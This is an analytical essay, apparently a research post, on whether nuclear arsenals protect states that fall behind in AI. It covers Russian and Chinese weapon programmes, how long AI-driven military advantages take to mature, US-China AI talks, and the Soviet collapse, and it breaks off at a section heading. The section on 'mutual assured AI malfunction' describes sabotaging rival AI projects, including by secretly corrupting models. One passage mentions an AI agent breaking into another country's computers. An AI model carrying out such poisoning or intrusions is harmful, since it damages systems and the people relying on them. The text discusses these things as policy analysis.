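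Russia began the Sarmat ICBM programme in 2010 or 2011 and planned to introduce the missile in 2018. It has flown successfully only twice, in April 2022 and May 2026. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Successful test launch of Sarmat ICBM* (2026) lists two known failures and a probable third between those flights. One of the failures destroyed the test silo. Officials kept promising deployment anyway. United24 Media's *Putin promises nuclear capable Sarmat deployment for seventh time after latest test* reports that in 2021 the commander of the missile forces promised it by the end of 2022. Putin claimed in early 2024 that troops had received the first missiles, then said in October 2025 that Sarmat was not yet on duty.

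Russia's latest promise is to have a first regiment of Sarmat missiles by the end of 2026 (Liang, *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, 2026). Satellite images from June show loading equipment beside an open silo in Siberia, and analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies think the crew may have loaded one section of a missile, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Defence24's *Satellite images leave no doubt. Russia is deploying Sarmat missiles* (2026) quotes the institute as writing in November that Sarmat "may have begun to enter service".

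*Burevestnik* is a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered engine. Its range would let it fly around radars and interceptors without entering space. Nearly a dozen tests failed. After one failure, an attempt to recover the missile from the sea killed five scientists and two soldiers. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported a successful long-range test in October 2025. Russia appears to be building a base for the missile north of Moscow, but by March 2026 it had finished only four of nine launcher garages.

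*Poseidon* is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean under water, where missile defences can't stop it. Trials began in December 2018, and the most recent known test was in October 2025. Russia has launched two submarines that can reportedly carry six Poseidons each, and plans to deliver the torpedo to the navy in 2027. As of March 2026, Kristensen and his co-authors did not believe Poseidon was operational. The list of posts on Podvig's Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) shows no further test of Burevestnik or Poseidon up to mid-October 2026.

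### What protects Russia now

Russia did not need any of these weapons to overcome existing US defences, because its 1,796 deployed warheads far outnumber the 44 American interceptors. Most of Russia's ability to retaliate comes from more ordinary weapons, which it has steadily replaced. Since 2010 it has deployed about 200 Yars missiles, most of them on mobile launchers, and its navy has eight modern Borei submarines.

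Russia has also taken cheaper steps against American sensors. At least five of its mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites. US officials say Russia is also developing a way to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Such a weapon could destroy satellites that track launchers or carry interceptors. But a Russian satellite thought to be part of the project seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025.

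Other parts of Russia's deterrent have declined. Podvig's site reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to have only three early-warning satellites left. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 per cent during 2025, and that Putin was far more interested in Burevestnik, Poseidon and a new medium-range missile.

### Doctrine and the end of New START

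Russia's fastest response, which required no new weapons, was to state when it might use nuclear weapons. The conditions in the doctrine Putin approved in 2024 include reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and any action against critical infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A cyberattack on Russian command systems could presumably meet the second condition.

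The doctrine also widened the circumstances in which a conventional attack might bring a nuclear reply. In 2020 the attack had to threaten the existence of the state, but now a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory is enough. A massed attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones may qualify once it crosses the border. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the armed forces changed their plans accordingly, and Putin may mainly have wanted to discourage NATO from intervening in Ukraine. Whatever the motive, any state that doubts its weapons would survive can threaten to use them sooner.

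The end of New START in February 2026 also left Russia free to deploy more than 1,550 strategic warheads, the limit the treaty had set for each side under its own counting rules. Washington rejected Putin's offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russian officials still promised to keep to them as long as the United States did.

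If that changed, Russia could load more warheads onto weapons it already has. Kristensen and his co-authors estimate that it has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, of which 386 are for bombers, 224 for submarines and 200 for land-based missiles. They estimate that loading the bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines would take months, and loading the land-based missiles could take several years. Three-quarters of the reserve could be ready within months. The extra warheads would help Russia overwhelm a missile defence but would help less against a first strike, because many of them would be at air bases that an attacker could easily destroy.

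### China's build-up

China kept a small arsenal for decades and then expanded it very quickly. The table combines the Pentagon's annual estimates with those of the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year of estimate | Chinese warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | more than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | more than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | more than 600 | Pentagon |
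| 2025 | low 600s | Pentagon |
| 2025 | about 600 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2026 | about 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

China's arsenal grew by roughly 100 warheads a year until 2024 and has hardly grown since. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, which would now require adding about 95 a year. Its reports since 2023 have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, though Schwartz and Horowitz repeated it in August 2026. American forecasts have been much too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon eventually counted.

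China's limited supply of plutonium may also slow the growth of its arsenal. It probably has enough for about 1,000 warheads and would have to produce more to go much higher. The most likely source is two new reactors, which Beijing says are for civilian use only.

**Silos.** In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found that China was building three silo fields in its northern deserts. Construction had started in March 2020. The fields have 320 silos, about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. They are also too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. China is also increasing the number of its older type of silo from 18 to 48. At three warheads per silo, the United States would have needed 54 warheads to attack all of China's silos before this expansion. Once construction is finished, it would need 1,104,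 more than 60 per cent of the warheads it has deployed.

Many of the new silos may still be empty. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images from several companies and found no sign of loading on that scale, though China could have loaded the silos when no satellite was overhead.

**Mobile missiles and submarines.** China's first solid-fuel mobile intercontinental missile, which appeared in 2006, could not reach the continental United States. Its successors can, and seven brigades now have a launcher that handles rough ground better. China's missile submarines have improved less. Even with the longer-range JL-3 missile, they cannot hit the continental United States from the South China Sea, where their main base is, though they could reach its north-west from waters farther north. China has delayed its next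 class of missile submarine, which should be quieter, and is still building the current one.

In July 2021 China launched a glider that circled the Earth before descending. It flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from an unexpected direction and release its warhead with little notice. In 2024 the Pentagon reported that China was probably developing such a weapon.

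China probably had five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025, and the Pentagon says Chinese missile forces practise launching on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his crews to fire at once. Kristensen and his co-authors warn that such evidence does not prove that China has formally changed its policy, since it might only want the ability to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. They also doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged the leaders of the missile force, would let it keep armed missiles in peacetime.

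China denies that any of this amounts to an arms race. It says it would never use nuclear weapons first and that it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires, but it has never said how large that minimum is. Officials call the Pentagon's claims exaggerated, but the government has not denied building the silo fields and has barely acknowledged them. Some officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome as deeply destabilising.

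### Why they built

China started digging the silos almost five years before President Trump ordered Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot explain them, but older American capabilities might. In 2023 the political scientist Taylor Fravel and two colleagues argued in Foreign Affairs that US strategy was fuelling China's nuclear expansion, and a pessimistic calculation supports them. If an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's arsenal and all 44 American interceptors then hit, China would need 540 warheads for ten to land, because only 54 would survive the strike and 44 of those would be intercepted. With 200 warheads, only 20 would survive, and the interceptors could in principle stop them all. If the first strike destroyed 95 per cent, China would need 1,080 warheads, close to the Pentagon's forecast for 2030.

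So China could have chosen an arsenal of this size for retaliation alone, but it might have chosen the same size for status or leverage. The types of weapon are better evidence of its motives.

Preparation for a regional war explains some of China's nuclear buildup. In 2018 China had 18 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam, and it now has about 300. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 would be suitable for delivering them. Small, precise weapons would be useful in a war over Taiwan but add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities. Still, only about 100 Chinese warheads are for regional missiles, compared with more than 400 for intercontinental ones.

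The idea that China is expanding its arsenal for prestige is harder to test. Chinese military doctrine gives nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", which may mean that Beijing expects a larger arsenal to improve its position generally, and China showed off new missiles at a parade in September 2025. But Beijing has said little about its new silos, and it would probably talk about them if it were building them mainly to impress others.

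The missile force and its suppliers had their own reasons to favour expansion. China has added about 21 million square feet to its missile-production and missile-force sites since 2020, and corruption was widespread. These interests may have made the programme bigger or more wasteful, but they are less convincing as its main cause, because construction continued after Xi removed the force's commanders.

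Kristensen and his co-authors think several motives together drove China's buildup, including survival, missile defence, prestige and the growth of other countries' arsenals. That seems right, but not every motive explains every weapon. The silos, early-warning satellites and longer-range mobile missiles make most sense as protection for China's ability to retaliate. The orbital glider does too, though it is more likely a hedge against future American defences than a response to current ones, which are not meant to stop Chinese missiles.

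Fear of American defences explains only part of what Russia did. Russia would have had to replace its Voevoda missiles anyway. Its leaders seem to have believed for a long time that American defences would one day threaten their deterrent, and that belief could justify Avangard and even Poseidon. But a government worried mainly about its ability to retaliate would probably have restored its early-warning satellites before spending two decades on exotic weapons. Putin's preference for the exotic weapons suggests he also wanted parity and prestige.

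### How long it took and what it cost

The length of the delay depends on the starting point, so the table gives both the time since the United States left the treaty and the time since work is known to have begun.

| Response | Work under way by | First fielded | Years since 2002 | Years since work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | 2004 | 2019 | 17 | at least 15 |
| Sarmat | 2010–11 | late 2026 at the earliest | 24 | 15 or more |
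| Burevestnik and Poseidon | before 2018 | not yet | over 24 | over 8 |
| Chinese silo fields | 2020 | by 2025, on the Pentagon's estimate | about 23 | about 5 |

New kinds of weapon took 15 years or more to develop, and some are still unfinished. Building more of an existing type took about five years. Loading stored warheads onto existing bombers and submarines would take months at most, and a leader can change doctrine by signing an order. A frightened government would probably start with measures such as higher alert and launch on warning because they are the quickest, even though they are riskier.

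These delays don't show how fast either country could have moved, because a clearer threat might have produced a faster response. American defences grew slowly, and neither country was in immediate danger of losing its whole deterrent. China had lived with a vulnerable arsenal since the 1960s, apparently by choice. Once it decided to expand, it roughly tripled its warheads in about five years.

Neither government publishes what these programmes cost, but the American Physical Society's estimate of $20 million for an additional missile allows a rough comparison. At that price, missiles for all 320 new Chinese silos would cost $6.4 billion, about 3.5 per cent of the $185 billion officially planned for Golden Dome. Warheads, silos and crews would add a good deal, and Chinese prices may differ. But even if the total were five times as high, it would be about a sixth of what the United States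 plans to spend.

These responses had other drawbacks. Launch on warning leaves less time to recognise a false alarm, and Russia's looser doctrine creates more ways for a conventional war to turn nuclear. Kristensen and his colleagues think Russia's modernisation and its threats over Ukraine contributed to decisions by the United States, Britain and France to enlarge their own arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington, Moscow and Beijing are all now trying to fill gaps they perceive in their deterrents, partly by deploying more weapons.

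### Whether this would work against an AI leader

Russia has kept a secure deterrent against the United States, whose economy is more than ten times as large at market exchange rates. This is good evidence that wealth alone does not disarm a nuclear rival. But the United States built 44 interceptors to stop a North Korean attack, not a Russian one, and Russia already had thousands of Soviet warheads. The record is therefore weak evidence of whether Russia could keep up with a much richer country that made an all-out effort to disarm it.

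China's record is a harder test, because its arsenal was small and American planners had a serious chance of destroying much of it. As far as outsiders can tell, China responded successfully. Kristensen and his co-authors now consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to destroy all of China's missiles, because the launchers can hide in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. Their judgement applies to present-day sensors and weapons, and China built this survivable force while it was only slightly behind in AI.

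Some of the weaker state's methods would still work if it fell much further behind. However good its AI, an attacker would need more warheads to destroy more silos and would find it no easier to see through a mountain. Launch on warning would be less dependable, since a rival with much better AI might disrupt it. Russia and China could see the United States leave a treaty, test interceptors and build satellites, but, as Winter-Levy concedes, they might not notice if it got better at analysing the intelligence it already had.

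China's silos also show that a response can look complete and still not work. In early 2024 American intelligence agencies reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. Around April and May, satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably while crews repaired them. The weakness had become public, and China seems to have fixed it. A government with far better AI might find many more such faults, and it would have good reason to keep its findings secret.

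## Whether a lagging state would have time to respond

China needed about five years to build its silo fields. Whether a state threatened by an AI leader would get that long depends, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, on how fast AI progress turns into an advantage over a rival and how fast the rival adapts. If the leader is faster, a *window of vulnerability* opens, a period in which the leader has a new capability that the rival cannot yet counter. This can happen even without a sudden advance in AI, because a threatened government may be slow to react for political or bureaucratic reasons.

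### From a discovery to a working force

Before a laboratory discovery can threaten a rival's missiles, engineers have to design and test a system based on it, and factories may have to build that system in quantity. The armed forces then have to deploy it, train people to use it and include it in their war plans.

AI can shorten design the most, because design is mostly thinking. It helps less with testing, since testing whether a navy can follow a submarine for a whole patrol takes as long as the patrol. Production depends on factories and materials. Training and planning depend partly on how quickly officers and political leaders come to trust the system.

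The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. In this example, AI makes design ten times faster, halves testing time and changes nothing else.

| Months needed | Interceptors in orbit | The same, with AI | Software to analyse intelligence | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 36 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Testing | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Production and deployment | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
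| Training and war plans | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 144 | 94 | 38 | 16 |

The interceptors still take almost eight years, while the software takes 16 months instead of more than three years. If robot factories cut production and deployment to six months, the interceptors would be ready in 40 months. The leading state could also skip some of the testing to save time, but it would then have less reason to trust the system to protect its cities.

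### What a rival can see

A rival can see satellites, interceptors and fields of underwater sensors being deployed. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule allowed three years to build Golden Dome, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. But AI that gets more out of data a state already collects requires no new construction that a rival could photograph. The United States could run it in existing data centres and aim existing missiles at the targets it found.

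A window of vulnerability lasts from the day the leader's system is ready until the day the rival's countermeasure is ready. Suppose the leader's interceptors will be ready in month 94. If the rival notices them in month 24, soon after production begins, and needs 60 months to build more missiles, it will finish in month 84 and there will be no window of vulnerability.

Suppose the leader's new software is ready in month 16 and the rival finds out a year later, in month 28. Even if the rival then needs only three months to put nets over roads and change how its launchers move, it will have been vulnerable for 15 months. If it needs 60 months, it will have been vulnerable for six years. The software is more dangerous because AI shortens more of the work and because the rival starts responding late.

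Secrecy also limits what the leader can do with such a window. Coercion requires convincing the rival that its launchers are exposed, and the rival would then move them and look for the leak. A hidden lead is therefore useful mainly to a state willing to attack.

The rival can also prepare for a breakthrough before detecting one. It can dig tunnels and build decoys after reading that AI might find its launchers, or it can learn of the danger from spies, as the Soviet Union did about its submarines. Preparing early ends the rival's period of vulnerability sooner, but a government that is guessing may protect the wrong weapons or put its forces on higher alert against a threat that does not exist.

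### How far ahead the leader is now

The American lead in AI models is short compared with any of these times. Estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Pimpale put it at about four to seven months. By the institute's latest estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leader's models can complete tasks roughly two to three times as long as those the lagging state's models can.

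Such comparisons can miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in the spring because hackers might exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The real gap may therefore sometimes be wider than the gap between public models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire judges that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

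The lead in chips may last longer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export limits at the time, but chip factories do take years to build, and a shortage of chips would limit how many copies of a model China could run.

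A state with better AI models may not gain a lead in weapons, because its rival will probably have similar models long before the weapons are ready. In the earlier example, a rival seven months behind would have equally good AI for 87 of the 94 months that the interceptors take, and could use it to design decoys against them. Even the analysis software takes 16 months, though the rival's AI would help less if the rival did not know about the software.

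The same few months' lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, and the follower's does too seven months later. By then the follower has reached the point where the leader's acceleration began, and the gap has grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to 70. But the follower, now researching just as fast, could close that gap in seven months. That would be too little time for the leader to build a missile defence, but perhaps enough to transform how it analyses intelligence.

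There are signs that AI progress is accelerating. For example, progress on cyber tasks has recently sped up. AI that helped build its successors would produce this pattern, but so would more spending on chips and researchers, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

### Catching up by copying

A threatened state can load more warheads or raise its alert level within months, but neither step narrows the gap in AI. Stealing the leader's models could close that gap overnight, at least until the leader trained a better one. TAG24 reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

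The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and Washington is trying to restrict the supply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China may buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said it was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own.

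### Why negotiation is difficult

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes catastrophe much more likely, even for the winner, and that the gains from winning may be smaller than they appear. If both governments shared this view, holding back would be in their own interest.

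Tan is less hopeful about a race that has already begun. A follower that expects nothing from second place has no reason to wait. Inspections could slow the race during development, but they would become unreliable near the end, when a last dash might win everything. To make second place worth having, Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the winner's gains. A lagging nuclear state could ask for such a promise, but the leader would have to keep the promise after it no longer needed the follower's cooperation.

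### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI, but not how to slow the race. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In September they promised that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also added a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

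Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, reporting only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

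Even Bessent's version would do little for a state that feared falling behind. A rule that a person must order an attack would still allow AI to locate the launchers for that person. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he lists sharing good ways to test advanced models as one of the dialogue's aims, but China would not learn from this how capable America's secret models were.

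The incident channel could be more useful. Experts told VOA that it might cover an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. A prompt explanation, if believed, could stop a government from mistaking an accident for the start of a first strike. Both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

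### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that cannot catch up or negotiate might try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this, and propose a system of deterrence based on it, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible escalating measures, including cyberattacks, "model poisoning" (secretly corrupting an AI system) and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat worked, each government would hold back its own AI projects, so nobody would have to carry it out.

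The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which a state with a secure second strike can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate. But sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so the saboteur must act on a forecast.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable forecasts are harder to make than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a warning sign appears 80 per cent of the time when the rival is close and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. When the sign appears, the chance that the rival is close is 31 per cent, so a government that attacked on every warning would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A government that waited for certainty might be too late.

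MAIM resembles an older proposal. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. Countries that joined would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Like MAIM, the moratorium would require governments to recognise a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. But it would give them an agreed limit to enforce, whereas rivals under MAIM may disagree about which projects justify an attack.

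*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more optimistic, noting that states can get better at monitoring and sabotaging each other's projects. But a leader that expects to win has little reason to let its rival do either.

Sabotage would also have to cause long delays. A follower seven months behind would need four successful attacks that each delayed the leader by two months, while the leader could attack the follower's projects in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that sabotage would succeed, because the leader could use its AI to strengthen its own networks. That might leave missiles as the follower's only effective means of sabotage, and firing them at data centres in the United States would risk nuclear war.

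Data centres in other countries would be safer to sabotage. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said on 20 November that he would forbid American companies to build any abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. He complained that exports of advanced chips had helped other countries catch up. Such a ban would also leave saboteurs fewer targets outside American territory.

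AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to MAIM's critics that the attempt to build superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not governments adopt MAIM. That answers the complaint that the proposal creates a reason to attack, but it does not show that the threats would deter anyone or that governments would stop at cyberattacks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals. Such a promise would be hard to believe, since the leading state could break it once it was strong enough. Winter-Levy points out, however, that governments know what nuclear war looks like, while life after a rival wins the AI race is much harder to picture and might not be so bad. This gives the lagging state's leader a reason to wait, even if waiting proves to be a mistake.

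### What the extra time is worth

*Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only temporarily protect a state without comparable AI. While the leader has doubts about a first strike, the follower can improve its forces, and better forces renew those doubts. But a follower without good AI cannot keep improving fast enough, and the leader's technology and industry eventually overwhelm it.

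On this view, China could probably hold out, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would need models and chips from another country, perhaps China. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed because they have fewer warheads and many depend on stronger countries for essentials, as North Korea does on China for coal and food.

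The leader might not need to strike. It could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while weakening the follower's industry with attacks it could deny. The post concedes this would be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which demand will bring a nuclear response. A government may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

The claim that the follower must eventually lose assumes that its countermeasures will stop working unless it has good AI of its own. Nets, tunnels and extra launchers do not need AI, so even Russia could keep the leader in doubt for as long as it could pay for such measures. That might be long enough if AI produces a burst of new military technology and progress then slows. If the new technology keeps coming for decades, Russia would have to keep countering it with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

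## What the Soviet collapse shows about losing behind a secure arsenal

The Soviet Union lost the Cold War with its nuclear arsenal intact. In the mid-1980s it had tens of thousands of warheads, and Lieber and Press date its assured ability to retaliate to more than 20 years earlier. In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Moscow did nothing to save them. Two years later the Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries. If a secure arsenal makes a rival's lead irrelevant, it is hard to explain why the Soviet Union lost so much after falling behind.

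### How far the Soviet economy fell behind

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that relative economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s, then slowed for 25 years. The slowdown got worse in the mid-1970s, and the growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Britain lagged Germany by even less between 1893 and 1913, 0.8 points a year, and this was enough to make British leaders rethink their foreign policy.

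Nobody knows exactly how large the Soviet economy was. The CIA estimated that it peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970, which many economists, including some at the agency, consider far too high. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose data Brooks and Wohlforth also use, put it at about 44 per cent in 1970 and 34 per cent in 1990. By these estimates, the American economy was between 1.8 and 2.9 times as large. Even the lower figures may be too high, because Soviet factories made many goods that were shoddy or useless. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million.

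The Soviet Union also spent a much larger share of its income on competing than the United States did. Brooks and Wohlforth put defence at 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. Foreign aid took about another 2 per cent. Moscow also sent its Eastern European allies energy and raw materials that it could have sold on the world market, and in return got goods that were often too poor to sell elsewhere.

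Brooks and Wohlforth add a cause that earlier accounts had mostly missed. From the late 1970s, Western companies increasingly developed new technology together and spread their production across several countries. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new agreements between companies a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Almost all such alliances were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union had to develop nearly everything inside its own bloc, just as new technology was becoming more expensive. Western governments restricted trade with it for security reasons, so it could not take part in this cooperation without first changing its foreign policy.

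### From decline to retreat

In 1968 the Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia to crush a reform movement. When the trade union Solidarity challenged Poland's communist government in 1980 and 1981, the Soviet leadership ruled out doing the same. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted".

Gorbachev at first raised planned military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan, expecting faster economic growth to pay for both. In October 1986 he warned his colleagues that the country was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. Growth did not recover, and he began making large unilateral concessions only in 1988. That December he announced a cut of half a million troops. He decided not to tell the public how much the country spent on defence, because the cut would then have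 seemed absurdly small.

If Gorbachev's ideas were the main reason for the retreat, we would expect officials who rejected those ideas to have fought it. Brooks and Wohlforth find that these officials' opposition was late and weak. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who later joined a coup against Gorbachev, remembered agreeing in 1985 that there was nothing left to invest in the economy and that the country had to think about cutting defence.

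This evidence has limits. Yazov was speaking 13 years later, and going along with a retreat is different from choosing one. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain only why Moscow changed its foreign policy, not why the Soviet Union broke up, and the hardliners mostly complained about the break-up.

### Reform, ideas, oil and nationalism

Decline made the old policy expensive, but it did not determine what Gorbachev would do instead. *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English 2002) criticises Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the influence of the "new thinkers" whom Gorbachev led. According to *Rethinking New Thinking*, a review of English's book, much of the literature treats their ideas as an improvised response to problems abroad. Gorbachev's refusal to use force in 1989 is hard to explain as improvisation. China's leaders faced mass protests in the same year and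 sent in the army. A more ruthless Soviet leader could have ended the subsidies to East Germany and kept his troops there for years.

His economic reforms also did a great deal of damage. The table gives Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, most of which are estimates.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | −12% | −13% |
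| Budget deficit as a share of output | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% | 14% | 20% |

The Soviet economy was still growing slightly when the Berlin Wall fell, and output crashed only afterwards. But the deficit had been rising since 1986, and Brooks and Wohlforth themselves blame Gorbachev's attempt to speed up growth for this. The long slowdown gave him a reason to reform, and the reform turned stagnation into a crisis.

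Cheap oil made the crisis worse. The world price roughly halved in 1986, and the Soviet Union depended on oil exports for foreign currency. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's first economic reforms after 1991, thought this was one of the main causes of the collapse. Cheap oil cannot explain the economic slowdown, which got worse in the late 1970s when oil was expensive, but it did leave less money to cushion the reforms. The country's foreign payments went from a small surplus in 1986 to a deficit of almost $12 billion in just the first half of 1990.

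Nationalism best explains why the Soviet Union not only lost its allies but also broke up. Russians were only about half of the population, and the other republics had their own borders and governments. Gorbachev's political reforms let nationalists organise and win elections. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Hardliners tried to stop the break-up with a coup in August 1991, but it failed within days and destroyed most of Moscow's remaining authority. That December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Nuclear weapons did not help Moscow hold the country together, because a government cannot plausibly threaten to bomb cities it claims as its own.

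### Whether the Strategic Defense Initiative mattered

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences, many of them in space, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Some writers credit SDI with winning the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a technological race it could not afford. According to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some role in the Soviet Union's dissolution.

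Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* checks this claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved its own large research effort on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and the defence industry had bundled them to get more reliable funding. Few went beyond studies on paper. The best known was Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser weapon. It failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor stopped within months.

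By then Moscow had found a cheaper approach. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev failed at Reykjavik to agree on limits to SDI. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. The proposals included missiles that would spin to spread the heat from a laser, and anti-satellite weapons. Engineers also studied a missile that would split into up to ten upper stages early in flight, giving the defence up to ten targets instead of one. The government approved the plans in 1987 and later that year effectively dropped its objections to SDI.

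Most of these weapons never entered service. One, a glider, flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as an answer to newer American defences. It was probably the forerunner of Avangard.

Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder, and he finds no evidence that the Soviet response to it added substantially to the military burden. His argument about spending is convincing, but it does not rule out an effect on Soviet fears. Gorbachev gave his warning about losing the arms race a week before the Reykjavik summit, but he had wider reasons to worry than SDI. Soviet officers had been alarmed since the early 1980s about how far behind they were in microelectronics, which affected almost every kind of weapon. America's general lead in technology therefore probably did more to change Soviet policy than its missile defence programme, which Soviet engineers expected to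 defeat cheaply.

### How a secure arsenal made retreat easier

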